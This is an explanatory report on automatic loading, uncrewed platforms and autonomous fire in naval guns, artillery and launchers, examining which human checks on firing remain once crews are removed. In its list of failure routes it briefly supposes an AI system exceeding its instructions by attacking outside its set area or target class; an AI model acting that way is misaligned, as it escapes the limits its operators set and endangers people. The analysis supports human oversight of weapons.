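# Automatic loading and autonomous fire in uncrewed warships, artillery and tanks

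## How a weapon can load and fire without a crew

An autoloader is a machine that takes shells and propellant from storage and loads a gun in place of a human loader. Engineers built the first ones around the start of the Second World War. Navies adopted them for large guns after the middle of the century, when people could not load fast enough to counter jet aircraft. Every Soviet and Russian main battle tank since the T-64 has had one, while American and British tanks have mostly kept a human loader. More recently, armies and navies have begun to operate armed vessels and vehicles with nobody aboard (uncrewed platforms) and to let software do part of the targeting. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, identifies, selects and attacks targets without human intervention in those tasks. This definition is close to the wording used in United Nations talks on the subject.

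A platform that combined all three could fire repeatedly at people without anyone deciding on any of the shots. Armies never meant human loaders to be a safeguard, but a loader who has to lift each shell can also refuse to lift it. The central question about such platforms is how much protection is lost when the loader is removed, and which other checks remain.

### The firing cycle

Whether or not a gun has a crew, someone or something must detect an object, identify it, select it from among the possible targets, decide to attack, aim, load, fire, reload and eventually take on more ammunition. The American M1 tank is a useful example of how people carry out these steps, because it has a hand-loaded gun and a crew of four (commander, gunner, loader and driver) whose work the US Army has studied closely. *M1 Tank Gunnery* (Meade, 1989) divided that work into acquiring a target, engaging it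 and assessing the result, and counted 4,618 patterns that an engagement could follow.

The crew searched for targets throughout the mission and identified each vehicle down to the variant, since one variant might carry an anti-tank missile and another might not. On some platforms, radar, cameras, infrared sensors and recognition software now do both jobs. *The US Navy Breaks New Ground with USV Autonomy*, an admiring article in the trade publication Ocean News, describes a demonstration for the US Joint Staff in which three drone boats patrolled with such sensors. Software aboard each boat detected, classified and tracked vessels that played the part of threats, and the boats then closed in on the contact together and simulated an attack. The article gives no figures for missed or mistaken contacts.

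The tank crew used a rule to select targets. A target was "most dangerous" if it had a weapon able to defeat armour and was firing, preparing to fire or facing the tank. It was "dangerous" if it had such a weapon but was doing none of these things, and "least dangerous" if it had no such weapon. If two targets were equally dangerous, the nearer one took priority. A computer can apply such a rule once sensors supply the inputs, and air-defence systems already do something similar. According to the encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026), Israel's Iron Dome locates incoming objects by radar and uses features such as direction and speed to determine whether each is a viable target.

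The commander made the decision to fire as a separate step. In Meade's example, a single enemy reconnaissance vehicle drives into view of a unit in a defensive position. The crews have found, confirmed and classified it, but most must still hold fire because a standing order reserves the shot for one tank in an ambush position so that the others stay hidden. The U.S. Army's training rules in *TC 3-20.31-120, Gunnery*, also require positive identification of the threat before the commander gives the command to fire, to prevent crews from shooting their own side. When a weapon works automatically, a person still makes a decision, but earlier and more generally, by switching it on for a certain area, period or class of target. That person may not know precisely what the weapon will strike, or when and where, according to an explainer on the UN talks by A News, a Turkish outlet.

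Machines had taken over much of the aiming long before anyone proposed to remove the crew. In the M1 tank, the gunner put the sight on the target and measured the range with a laser. A ballistic computer then calculated the correction, and a small box appeared in the sight when the gun was armed and in line. The loader put in the type of round the commander had ordered and called "UP". To fire, the gunner announced "ON THE WAY", waited one second and pressed an electric trigger. The trigger closes a circuit, which a signal from a computer or a radio receiver can also close.

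An autoloader does the human loader's work, and the gain is greatest with heavy ammunition. A 155-mm artillery shell weighs about 45 kg. People can typically load four a minute, while an autoloader can load eight to twelve. During a long bombardment, guns fire only one or two rounds a minute, so the autoloader's main advantage is that it does not tire.

The decision to fire again is an easily missed step in reloading. Meade treated each shot of the main gun as a separate engagement, after which the crew assessed the effect, looked at what had changed and decided whether to begin another. In a hand-loaded tank, the crew therefore made this decision after every shell. An automatic weapon also needs a condition for stopping, but its designers write it in advance.

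In Meade's figures, all but 66 of the 4,068 patterns in which the gunner fires include at least one response to an equipment failure, such as cranking the turret round by hand or changing to the auxiliary sight. These are counts of possible patterns, not of actual failures, but they show how much of a crew's repertoire consists of working around faults. With nobody aboard, a fault that the designers have not provided for either stops the gun or remains uncorrected while the gun carries on.

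### How much ammunition the weapon can reach

How long a gun can keep firing depends on three supplies of ammunition. The first is the ready rounds, such as the shells in an autoloader's magazine, which the weapon can fire before a person or another machine must resupply it. The second is the ammunition stored elsewhere in the platform, and the third is ammunition brought from outside by truck, crane or another ship.

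In many tanks the autoloader holds only part of the ammunition, and the crew must later move the rest into it by hand. Without a crew, the tank can't fire those remaining shells unless its designers add a machine to transfer them or place all the ammunition within the autoloader's reach. An unmanned turret makes the second arrangement easier. The Russian T-14 has an unmanned turret, though its crew still sits in a separate capsule.

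A tank autoloader in good condition loads ten to twelve rounds a minute, so a twenty-round magazine would last about two minutes.

### Uncrewed, automatically loaded, autonomous

A weapon can be uncrewed, autonomous or automatically loaded without being either of the others, though people often conflate the three. Ocean News objects to using "unmanned" and "autonomous" interchangeably because doing so obscures how many people it takes to operate and maintain a vessel with nobody on it.

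The American MQ-9 Reaper, a remotely piloted aircraft, is uncrewed, but it neither loads itself nor chooses its own targets. Ground staff hang its missiles under the wings before take-off, and a crew at a distant control station chooses the targets. The Russian T-72 tank loads automatically, but it has three soldiers aboard, and they choose what to shoot at. The nearest example of a weapon that has only autonomy in choosing targets is the US Navy's Phalanx, a close-in weapon system (a short-range mount that defends a ship against incoming missiles) that can engage automatically. It sits on a crewed ship, and sailors refill its magazine. The example is imperfect because the gun feeds itself from that magazine, but this feed is part of the gun, as in any machine gun, and doesn't replace a human loader as an autoloader does.

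Artificial intelligence is separate from all three. A News notes that some autonomous weapons do not rely on it, and a weapon that fires at anything approaching at high speed may need only a radar and a few fixed rules.

### In, on and out of the loop

The human role in an attack is usually described relative to a "loop". With a human in the loop, the weapon fires only after a person approves that attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon fires by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, it fires by itself and nobody can stop it in time. The terms apply to a weapon in a given mode and situation, so switching a gun's mode can change which term applies.

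Writers disagree about which weapons belong in which category. *Warfare* uses "on the loop" for weapons whose target a person still selects, such as a rifle that times its own shot. It classes Phalanx, Iron Dome and an activated sentry gun as out of the loop, even though a commander can switch the sentry gun off, on the ground that a human monitors and reacts so much less well than the machine. Under the definitions given above, an attentive sailor at a Phalanx console would be on the loop if there were time to intervene, but out of the loop if the missile were two seconds away.

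The dispute over labels is thus about whether an off switch counts as human supervision when there is no time to use it. This matters for "meaningful human control", a standard with several competing definitions, because a nominal supervisor may have no power over any particular shot.

### What the loader could do, and what is left

The older manuals do not suggest that armies gave the loader a say in whether to fire. *FM 18-18*, the field manual for the M36, an American tank destroyer of the Second World War, describes a gun designed for one man, the gunner, to aim, lay and fire, with an assistant to handle the ammunition. The loader on the M1 tank heard the commander's fire command, which included a short description of the target ("TANK", "TRUCK", "TROOPS"), and so had some idea of what the next round was for, but did not have to confirm it.

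More people have the power to stop a gun than to fire it, at least where safety is concerned. *Check Firing and Cancel Check Firing*, the instructions for a naval gunfire simulator, lets anyone who notices an unsafe situation order "check firing". The ship then stops firing at once, and only the person who gave the order can lift it. West Point MWR's *Tronsrue Indoor Shooting Range Safety Brief* likewise lets anyone who sees an unsafe act call a cease-fire. Both rules come from training or recreation. The U.S. Army and Marine Corps' *Range Safety* (2025) requires an officer in charge to determine when it is safe to fire and obtain final clearance, but the regulation is only advisory for deployed units in combat. None of these documents establishes a formal veto for loaders or shows how often a loader has actually held back a round.

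Replacing the loader with a machine therefore removes an informal but real check. One fewer person knows what the gun is doing and can shout if something is wrong, and carrying out an unlawful order takes one fewer person. The difference can be larger in artillery, where a self-propelled gun section in the US Army of the mid-twentieth century had eight people. The autoloader also removes the limit that human fatigue set on the rate of fire. But a loader busy with shells inside a turret may not see the target well, and one who trusts the commander will load for a mistaken shot as readily as for a correct one.

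Other checks, such as a firing interlock, can remain after an autoloader replaces the human loader. A firing interlock is a switch, key or circuit that prevents a weapon from firing until a set condition holds. The hand-loading drill in *TM 9-2350-222-10-2*, a US Army manual for a vehicle with a 165-mm gun, begins with a safety switch set to SAFE. The crew moves the switch to FIRE only in the last step of loading, after closing the breech and making sure that it is fully seated. This condition concerns the state of the gun, not who is in front of it. With an autoloader, the designers must choose what will move the switch. If a sensor moves it as soon as the breech closes, the interlock still prevents loading accidents but no longer involves anyone's judgement. If the interlock requires a key that a person must turn, or a circuit that only a person can close, someone must still decide to let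 the gun fire.

With remote authorisation, the platform does everything up to the shot, then waits for a person to approve it over a communications link. If the link fails, this check remains only if the platform holds fire without a signal. A platform that continues on its last orders could fire without approval when nobody can see what it is doing. Ocean News reports that the US Navy wants to move away from having many operators for one vehicle, because every operator aboard ship needs a bunk and meals. Having fewer operators per vessel would also weaken the check, because each request to fire would get less attention.

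A limited supply of ammunition is the crudest check on an uncrewed gun and in some ways the most dependable. A gun that has used up its ready rounds and cannot reach any others stops firing, whatever its software is doing. This limits the harm but does not prevent it, because the gun can still fire everything in its first magazine.

### Five ways to fire on people without a human decision

There are at least five ways a platform could fire on people without a person deciding on that attack. They differ in their causes, the checks that might stop them and the kinds of evidence about them.

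1. A mechanical or software fault fires the gun or keeps it firing. A physical interlock is the natural defence, provided that the same fault does not disable it. Accident investigations are the best evidence, since they deal with failures that have happened.

2. A weapon in an automatic mode misidentifies people, or a vehicle or aircraft carrying them, as a proper target. Every component may work as designed. A supervisor can prevent the attack only with enough time and with some source of information other than the display that is wrong. Accident investigations bear on this too, and so do experiments on how people supervise machines.

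3. A commander deliberately delegates the decision, by activating a weapon that will then choose among whatever enters an area. No interlock helps, because the person with the key has turned it on purpose. Design documents show which weapons permit this, and national rules show who may order it. Neither can establish what happened in a given attack, for which one needs evidence from combat.

4. An intruder seizes control through the communications link, the software or its suppliers. *Warfare* names hacking and software bugs among the drawbacks of autonomous weapons but gives no case of either in a weapon. Security tests can show that a way in exists. They say little about how likely anyone is to use it against an armed platform, and accident records may be silent on a method that nobody has yet tried.

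5. An AI system exceeds its instructions, for example by attacking outside the area or the class of targets that its operators set. This differs from an ordinary fault in that the system may be pursuing its assigned task competently, by means that nobody authorised. It can arise only where AI has some control over the weapon, so an older automatic gun with fixed rules is no guide to it. The evidence comes mostly from simulations and from tests of AI systems in other settings, and how far their results carry over to a platform with a loaded gun is itself uncertain.

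## Design documents: what warships can fire without a human

A commander can let a weapon fire on its own only if its designers built in a mode for it. The main public evidence about such modes comes from manuals, manufacturers' data and reports to legislatures. For warships the record is fairly long. Navies removed the crews from many gun mounts decades ago, and since 1980 the US Navy has had a gun at sea that can select its own targets.

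### Guns with nobody on the mount

The 5-inch Mark 45, the standard main gun on American destroyers, has nobody in its turret but still needs a good many people to operate it. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *5"/54 MK 45 LWGM*, an undated US Navy training sheet on an older version of the gun, the whole crew works below the main deck. Ammunition handlers in the magazine load shells and powder cases by hand into a hoist that carries them up to a twenty-cell drum. Machinery then sets the fuse, lifts the round to a cradle behind the barrel, rams it into the breech, closes the breech and, after the shot, ejects the empty case.

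On an ordinary peacetime watch, three people run the gun, with twenty rounds already in the drum. At general quarters, when the ship is ready for battle, the crew is eleven, eight of whom load or pass ammunition. An uncrewed ship could in principle carry this gun and fire the rounds in the drum, but it would need new machinery in the magazine to fire more than twenty.

The people below deck do not normally choose the target. The gun receives separate orders for where to point, what fuse setting to use, whether to load once or continuously, and when to fire. The Federation of American Scientists' *MK 86 Gun Fire Control System* describes an older arrangement in which the loading and firing orders come from a fire control system whose operators select its mode. On Arleigh Burke-class destroyers, the ship's command software assigns up to four ships or aircraft for the gun system to track, while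 up to ten targets on shore are entered at a console, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *MK 34 Gun Fire Control System*. Assigning a target is a separate step from firing at it, but the Mark 45's loading sequence is the same whether a person or a computer sent the firing order.

### How long the ready rounds last

The time that a gun needs to empty its magazine follows from two published figures:

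time in seconds = 60 × ready rounds ÷ rounds per minute

The Mark 45 fires 20 rounds a minute, so its 20-round drum lasts 60 seconds, or 75 seconds when the gun has to set fuses and slows to 16 a minute. The Italian OTO 127/54 Compact holds 66 rounds in three drums and fires 40 a minute, so they last 99 seconds. The Turkish MKE 76 mm gun, in service since 2023, holds 80 rounds and fires 80 a minute, so they last 60 seconds. Phalanx, the close-in weapon system on many American and allied ships, holds 1,550 rounds and can fire 3,000 or 4,500 a minute, according to the maker's brochure, General Dynamics Ordnance and Tactical Systems' *PHALANX Close-In Weapon System (CIWS)* (2024). Its magazine lasts 31 seconds at the lower rate and about 21 at the higher.

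These times are minimums because they assume the gun never pauses or jams. A gun firing one round every few minutes could make the same magazine last for hours.

The rate of fire matters more for supervision. If a supervisor needs ten seconds to notice a mistake and stop the gun, the Mark 45 could fire three shells in that time, the OTO gun six or seven, the MKE gun thirteen and Phalanx 750 rounds.

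Phalanx fires in bursts. *Description for Phalanx*, an entry on NavWeaps, a reference site that compiles published naval data, gives burst lengths of 60 or 100 rounds for the first version. Later versions match the burst to the type of target. At 3,000 rounds a minute, a 100-round burst takes two seconds, so a supervisor is unlikely to interrupt a burst that has started in error but may be able to prevent the next one.

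### Phalanx in automatic mode

Phalanx puts its radars, computer and gun on one mount. In a brochure, General Dynamics claims that Phalanx is the only close-in system in service capable of "completely autonomous" operation, from searching for a target to checking whether it has been destroyed. The company makes and sells the gun, so the claim is best read as a description of what the system can do. The brochure does not mention who may permit it to fire, or even that it has a manual mode.

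*Close-In Weapon System Radar*, a US Navy course text for the sailors who maintain and operate such systems, describes the following steps for Phalanx in automatic mode.

1. A search radar looks for incoming objects. Since the Block 1 version of 1988, it has covered the sky from the horizon to directly overhead.

2. The computer evaluates which of them are threats. According to NavWeaps, Block 1 ranks the first six that it detects at about 9,100 metres.

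3. A second radar tracks the chosen target and aims the gun.

4. The gun opens fire at about 3,600 metres. The radar follows both the target and the stream of outgoing rounds, an arrangement that the Federation of American Scientists call closed-loop fire control, and the computer corrects the aim by the distance between the two.

5. The computer assesses whether it has destroyed the target, then ceases fire.

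The distances give a rough idea of how long a supervisor has. The course text gives the speed of anti-ship missiles as Mach 0.9 for slower types and above Mach 2 for faster ones, or roughly 300 and 700 metres a second. A slow missile would cover the 5,500 metres between ranking and opening fire in about 18 seconds and a fast one in about 8, leaving another 12 or 5 seconds before impact. An operator who is already watching the right display could probably veto the first burst against a slow missile, but would barely have time to read the screen if the missile were fast, and so would be out of the loop.

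Neither the brochure nor the course text gives the criteria the computer uses to evaluate a threat. NavWeaps reports that in a 1977 trial aboard USS Bigelow, a pre-production gun picked out small missile-like targets against nearby islands despite heavy jamming. This is limited evidence of how well the computer evaluates threats, because it tested whether the gun could tell a missile from the background, which is easier than telling an enemy aircraft from a friendly one.

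The difference matters because some of the gun's other targets, unlike missiles, have people aboard. The course text lists fast, low-flying aircraft among the targets that Phalanx engages automatically. The current version, Block 1B, added an infrared camera for use against small boats and helicopters. The text establishes that Phalanx can fire on aircraft without a person's decision, but it does not make clear whether the automatic mode also covers boats.

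### Who turns the automatic mode on

Sailors control Phalanx from a local panel or from a remote panel in the ship's combat information centre, the room from which officers direct a fight. In manual mode, the computer finds the target, identifies it as a threat and displays a recommendation to fire, and the operator then fires the gun. In automatic mode the computer also fires the gun, so this one action is the difference between a human in the loop and a human on the loop. In either mode, the operator can break off an engagement with a manual override.

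The course text does not name the officer who may order the automatic mode. The attack on the American frigate USS Stark gives some evidence of how one crew handled the choice of mode. On 17 May 1987, an Iraqi fighter hit the ship with two Exocet missiles in the Persian Gulf and killed 37 of the crew. The Navy's inquiry report, which the U.S. Navy (2018) released with many redactions, found that Phalanx stayed in stand-by throughout the attack. Neither the officer then in charge of the ship's weapons nor the technician on watch switched it even to manual. The Phalanx operator had left the room about nineteen minutes before the first missile struck, and nobody had told the officer in charge of weapons.

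Stark's captain told reporters afterwards that he normally kept the gun in manual because in automatic it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile (Los Angeles Times, *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*). An industry source questioned this explanation in the Los Angeles Times' *Stark's Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning*. Other sources told the newspaper that in manual the gun would not open fire by itself, though its radar should have kept tracking and sounded an alarm.

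The case supports arguments both for and against relying on a human check. The captain treated automatic fire as a danger to friendly and neutral aircraft and used the mode switch to guard against it, which is how a human check should work. But the crew tracked the fighter for about eight minutes, and the ship never fired a weapon. Someone who favours automatic defence can fairly argue that a check which depends on an attentive operator also fails when the operator is absent. Phalanx might not have saved the ship in any mode, because a wrongly connected wire had intermittently made it fail one of its self-tests. The case also covers only one ship's practice in 1987, and navies may set the switch differently today.

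On some American ships without Aegis, the larger combat system on cruisers and destroyers, the Ship Self-Defense System connects the Phalanx gun with radars, short-range missiles and decoys. According to the course text, crews can set the system either to display a recommendation to engage or to fire the weapons itself. The text's justification is that less than a minute passes between first detecting an anti-ship missile and engaging it.

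### Aegis and its pre-set rules

Aegis defends a ship at much longer range than Phalanx, which covers only the last few kilometres. The US Navy first deployed Aegis in 1983. *The shield of the fleet* (Watermolen, 2025), an article from the Navy laboratory that helps to develop the system, divides an engagement into four stages. First, radar detects an approaching object. Second, computers merge data from several sensors into a single track. Third, operators select a weapon, and the system calculates when to fire and where the missile will meet the target. Fourth, the missile launches and radar guides it.

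In this account a person chooses the weapon, but Watermolen also quotes the laboratory's Aegis director as saying that the system automates "critical tasks" when speed is essential. The article does not specify whether launching is one of them. The U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021) describes a system that is automated from detection to kill and can track more than 100 targets. That description could apply whether or not a person presses the button to fire.

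Outside analysts are more explicit. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, lists Aegis with Phalanx among weapons that can select and engage targets without a human under defined conditions. The think tank CNAS (2021) says more generally that the US military has deployed weapons with autonomy in every function of an engagement.

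A crew sets the "defined conditions" in advance. For instance, it might set the system to engage any track that approaches above a certain speed, below a certain height and without a friendly identification signal. If the system is in an automatic mode and a track meets all the conditions, it fires without further human approval. Whoever sets the conditions has to make them broad enough to cover an attack, while foreseeing which innocent aircraft might also meet them. The conditions can also become wrong while they are in force, for example if a friendly aircraft's identification equipment fails.

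Watermolen does not specify the conditions or explain how a crew would halt an automatic engagement. Such details evidently exist in manuals that the public does not see. The U.S. Department of Defense's *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a specification for combat system manuals, requires them to describe the manual, semiautomatic and automatic ways of assigning a threat to a weapon, along with reaction times and the zones into which each weapon cannot fire. This is decent evidence that the Navy regards automatic assignment as an ordinary feature of a combat system. It does not show which ships also fire automatically, because assignment comes before launch.

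### Armed ships without crews

All of these weapons are on crewed ships. American plans would put missiles on uncrewed ones, though the plans have changed repeatedly. The Congressional Research Service's *Navy Large Unmanned Surface and Undersea Vehicles* (2024) covered large and medium types of surface vessel. The large type was to have 16 to 32 missile tubes. The vessels would act as extra magazines for crewed warships, so that the fleet would lose fewer of its weapons if it lost one ship.

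In 2025 the Navy merged the two into a single programme, the Modular Attack Surface Craft. Admiral Daryl Caudle, who became head of the Navy that summer, called the large vessel "mission-restricted and unaffordable" in written answers to the Senate, The Cipher Brief reported. The new craft would carry its sensors or weapons in shipping containers. The War Zone's *Navy Unmasks Its Vision For Fleet Of Uncrewed Modular Surface Attack Craft* lists long-range strikes among the craft's possible missions. The most likely weapon was the Mk 70, a container with four missile tubes that can fire Tomahawk cruise missiles or SM-6 missiles, according to a press report in the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Large Unmanned Surface Vessels (USVs)* (2026). One container holds far fewer missiles than the earlier plan allowed, although a vessel might carry more than one.

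That programme has ended too. Gassler and Trinque (2026), in *Maritime Unmanned Surface Vessels*, told a Senate subcommittee in April 2026 that the Navy had cancelled the competition and replaced it with a "Medium Unmanned Surface Vessel Family of Systems". Companies that complete a demonstration at sea become eligible for production contracts, and the Navy wants the first vessels in fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026. Containers, which could hold weapons, remain central to the plan. Rebecca Gassler runs the Navy's purchasing of robotic systems and Rear Admiral Derek Trinque directs its surface warfare branch, so their testimony is good evidence of what the Navy intended that month, but weaker evidence of what it will buy, given how briefly the previous plan lasted.

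The Navy already has prototypes, including Sea Hunter, Seahawk and Defiant. Defiant came out of a Pentagon research project called No Manning Required Ship. The Congressional Research Service says the Navy uses the prototypes to run experiments and reduce technical risk, so they are not evidence of an armed fleet. Saronic's Marauder and Saildrone's Spectre are American commercial designs, and builders in China and Turkey have developed armed uncrewed boats.

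Congress has pushed towards ships that people cannot live on. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 barred construction contracts for the first Modular Attack Surface Craft until the Navy certified that they would be purpose-built, without support systems for humans. As worded, this clause covers only that programme, which has been cancelled. Another clause requires the propulsion and electrical systems of medium and large uncrewed surface vessels to run for 720 hours (30 days) without maintenance. Neither clause sets a test for the controls on the weapons.

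The Navy has also said little about this publicly. Gassler and Trinque promise that crewed ships "will assure command and control" of uncrewed ones in the hardest combat conditions. They do not specify whether a person must approve each launch, or what a vessel should do with its missiles if it loses contact. The question has practical importance because the Navy's budget request for the cancelled craft described them deploying for weeks and operating both independently and alongside other ships. The testimony also mentions vessels that contractors would own and operate, but does not state whether these could be armed. The Congressional Research Service lists the Navy's concept of operations and the risk of miscalculation or escalation at sea as open issues for Congress.

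These gaps are not yet enough to conclude that the Navy plans to let such vessels fire by themselves. A launcher in a container could require a coded signal from an officer for every missile, or it could accept a general permission that lasts for days, and a brochure would look the same either way. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a weapon enters service. It wants the government to certify such design choices before awarding a contract, which may still be possible for the medium vessels.

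### Who reloads

Every weapon described here must eventually be refilled, either by people or by machinery that its published design does not yet include. The table shows the differences.

| Weapon | Ready rounds | Shortest time to fire them | Reloading at sea | Stated human role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark 45, 5-inch (US) | 20 | 60 seconds | Handlers load the hoist by hand; up to eight people at general quarters | Crew below deck; gun fires on an order from a panel or fire control system |
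| OTO 127/54 Compact (Italy) | 66 | 99 seconds | Not specified | Remote control |
| MKE 76 mm (Turkey) | 80 | 60 seconds | Not specified | No crew on the mount |
| Phalanx (US) | 1,550 | About 21 seconds | At least two extra people, under five minutes | Manual: operator fires. Automatic: computer fires, operator can override |
| Mk 70 container launcher (US) | 4 missiles | No rate published | Normally in port | Not specified for uncrewed vessels |

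Phalanx is the quickest to refill. According to NavWeaps, changing the magazine takes two men 10 to 30 minutes on the first version, and less than five minutes on later ones, which use a pre-loaded cassette. But an uncrewed ship might not get through even one magazine, because a jam would end the firing if no sailor were there to clear it. NavWeaps reports that a newer, heavier round tended to dent its cartridge case in the feed system and jam the gun, and that in the late 1990s Phalanx was available for use only 72 to 81% of the time.

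Missile tubes are harder to refill. Warships normally reload a vertical launch system in port, where a crane lowers each missile in its canister into a tube, though the US Navy has tested ways of doing it at sea. The work is delicate because the canisters are long and heavy and the ship rolls. Launchers built into containers may shorten the stop, since a port crew could in principle swap an empty launcher for a full one, but the vessel would still have to return to port.

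With one Mk 70, an uncrewed vessel could therefore fire four missiles between port visits. Counting rounds is a poor way to compare these with the Mark 45 gun's twenty shells, because a single Tomahawk can destroy a building hundreds of kilometres inland, while the shells can reach only targets near the ship.

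## Design documents: what artillery, launchers and tanks can fire without a human

Armies moved crews away from their guns later than navies did, and in most cases only a few metres, into an armoured cab or hull on the same vehicle. Some of these guns now load, aim and fire on commands from a keyboard, so in principle the commands could come by radio instead of from people in the cab. Makers publish exact figures for loading and aiming, but much less about who gives the command to fire or how many shells one command covers.

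### One fire mission on an automatic howitzer

Archer is a Swedish 155-mm howitzer on a truck chassis, in service with Sweden, Britain and Ukraine. Its maker, BAE Systems, states in the 2023 brochure *ARCHER Mobile Howitzer 6x6* that the crew loads, aims and fires the gun from inside the cab. The RCH 155, from the Franco-German company KNDS, has an uncrewed gun module on the back of a Boxer armoured vehicle, with two people in front. Germany has formed a battalion that is due to be its first unit to field the gun, according to Army Recognition's *German Army Activates New Artillery Battalion to Field RCH-155 Self-Propelled Guns*.

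A howitzer's crew usually cannot see the target and fires at coordinates instead. Archer's computer can receive these directly from a forward observer or a battery command post, according to Janes' *BAE Systems Bofors begins trials for HX2-based Archer* (2020). Militarnyi's *Archer ACS destroyed enemy D-20 howitzers* describes how one Ukrainian brigade's drone unit found camouflaged Russian guns and passed the coordinates to another brigade's Archer crews. The crew enters the coordinates and the later stages run automatically, the Kyiv Post reports. Nobody at the gun identifies the target, so the gunners have little chance of noticing if the observer has mistaken a farm for a command post.

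The computer then calculates the direction, elevation and charge. According to *Archer 6x6 Artillerisystem 08*, an online history of the gun that draws on former engineers at its maker, the inputs include weather reports, the gun's position from an inertial navigation system, the temperature of the propellant and the speed of the shells, which a radar above the barrel measures.

Next the machinery picks a shell, sets its fuze and adds propellant. Archer sets electronic fuzes by induction, without touching them. The RCH 155 does this while the rammer pushes the shell into the breech, according to KNDS's product page, *RCH 155*. Propellant comes in modules, and using more of them sends the shell further. Neither gun carries enough modules to fire all its shells at long range. At six modules a shot, Archer's 108 full modules are enough for 18 of its 21 shells, and the RCH 155's 144 modules are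 enough for 24 of its 30.

While the computer lays the gun, a firing interlock prevents it from firing toward nearby hills and other obstacles, which is the interlock's only function. A laser on the cab roof maps these obstacles. The laser is part of a remote-controlled machine-gun mount that some of the Archers Sweden gave to Ukraine lack, so those guns cannot make the map automatically.

The evidence is weakest on the firing command. According to an older brochure, BAE Systems' *Archer 155MM FH 77 BW L52* (2016), the system can handle firing "automatically or manually". This could mean that the gun fires as soon as it is aimed, or only that the computer closes the firing circuit after a crew member orders it to. The online history adds that one person could in theory fire the gun alone, and that a lanyard (a pull cord) serves as a backup. Together, these sources make it likely that a person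 starts each mission, but they do not establish that a person approves each shell.

Archer and the RCH 155 can both fire several shells on different trajectories so that they land together. Archer can do this with four to six shells, and KNDS's German-language brochure *RCH 155* (2024) illustrates five arriving within two seconds at a range of 12 km. When they do this, the computer has to time every shot, so the crew can't pause between shots to reconsider. In ordinary shelling, an observer who sees the first shell land in the wrong place can call a halt, but here the shells land too close together for that.

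A longer fire mission leaves more opportunities to stop it. Archer takes about three minutes to fire its 21 shells by BAE's figures, or two and a half according to *Sniper accuracy and long range*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. In that time, an alert observer with a working radio could call a halt and save some of the people under the later shells.

### Shells that find their own targets

One of Archer's shells, BONUS, selects its own targets, although the gun's computer does not. The shell has a range of 35 km and releases two submunitions over the target area. Each uses its own sensors to search for a vehicle and fires a metal penetrator down through the roof. BAE lists armoured personnel carriers, self-propelled guns and tanks as targets, all of which normally have people inside.

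The gunners choose where and when to fire, and the submunition then selects which vehicle to attack. The shell is therefore arguably an autonomous weapon system, even though the howitzer is not. The counterargument is that BONUS searches only a small area for a short time, after people have decided that enemy armour is there. BAE claims more than one hit per shell on average, but its brochure does not give the rate at which the sensors mistake other vehicles for armoured ones.

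### What makers mean by "autonomous"

Artillery brochures often call guns "autonomous", usually meaning that they can work without other units. Archer has a crew, but BAE Systems' web page *ARCHER Mobile Howitzer* links the gun's "autonomous operation" to its onboard ballistic computer. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence calls Archer fully autonomous because it does not need separate survey teams to establish its position.

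KNDS states on its product page that the RCH 155 "will also be capable of future fully autonomous driving and firing". In its 2024 brochure, the company described this future capability as remote-controlled driving and firing, and Janes reported that at the Eurosatory arms fair in 2026 it spoke only of unmanned operation. The difference matters because with remote control a person still fires the gun. All three statements concern a future version, so they are evidence of what KNDS thinks customers may want rather than of what the gun does now.

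The brochure also includes a drawing of the gun firing at a moving ship. A radar tracks the ship as it turns, a fire control centre processes the data, and the howitzer engages four times. The radar replaces the observer who would otherwise send coordinates, which makes the process close to the loop Phalanx uses against missiles. The drawing does not make clear whether a person approves each engagement. If nobody has to, a howitzer that people think of as remotely controlled could fire by itself without any change to the gun.

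### The K9 and its robotic resupply vehicle

South Korea's K9 is probably the most important case because so many have been sold. Its maker, Hanwha, has sold more than 1,700 to over ten countries, according to Asia Business Daily's *'K-Defense Star' K9 Self-Propelled Howitzer, Upgraded with Unmanned Operation and Extended Range*. Most are only partly automatic. The K9 and K9A1 load shells by machine, but people load the propellant, which limits the gun to six rounds a minute. The newer K9A2 loads both by machine and fires at least nine rounds a minute, according to European Security & Defence's *Thunderstruck* (2022).

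Hanwha told Janes in 2021 that the K9A2 will also aim itself at targets that a command system assigns. Commanders can assign targets before the gun reaches its firing position, which saves time when return fire is a threat. However, several minutes may then pass between the decision to fire and the first shot, and civilians may arrive at the target in that time.

The K9 stands out for its resupply vehicle, the tracked K10, which drives up to the howitzer and passes ammunition across by conveyor. The K10 carries 104 shells and 504 units of propellant, and its crew of four can transfer ten rounds a minute without getting out, according to Miller, in *AUSA*. At that rate, transferring the K9's 48 shells takes just under five minutes. A Hanwha representative put it at about 15 minutes in Overt Defense's *AUSA 2024* (2024). The shorter time may not include lining up the vehicles. The same representative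 said that designers plan for 100 rounds per gun per day, which the K9A2 can roughly meet with one refill.

A K9A2 supplied by a full K10 could thus fire 152 shells without anyone lifting one, about seven times what Archer carries. This largely removes the crude safeguard of a small magazine, but only where a K10 is available, and buyers order fewer K10s than howitzers. Egypt is to receive 39 K10s for 216 howitzers, and Australia is building 15 for 28, according to EDR Magazine's *ADEX 2025*.

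Hanwha's next version, the K9A3, is still a concept. It would have an uncrewed turret and a crew of two, and could operate without a crew in some situations, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Hanwha Aerospace unveils concept for next-generation K9A3 self-propelled howitzer*. The guns would drive themselves to their positions or follow a crewed vehicle in convoy. Depending on the situation, one person would control one gun or a few people would command a battalion, Bizhankook reports. At nine rounds a minute per gun, a battalion of 18 guns would fire 162 shells a minute. A few people could approve a plan for that many shells but could not examine each shot.

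### Launchers with nobody aboard

Rocket and missile launchers are easier to operate without a crew than howitzers, because their ammunition arrives in sealed containers and nothing has to be rammed into a breech. The US Marine Corps already has an uncrewed launcher in service, the Navy/Marine Corps Expeditionary Ship Interdiction System (NMESIS), which carries two anti-ship missiles on a light truck chassis with no cab. Marines drive it by remote control or have it follow another vehicle, and they order the launch from a distance.

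As with BONUS, part of the target selection happens after launch. People choose the target, but the Naval Strike Missile that NMESIS fires has to identify it, possibly among merchant ships, by comparing the ships its infrared seeker detects with stored data.

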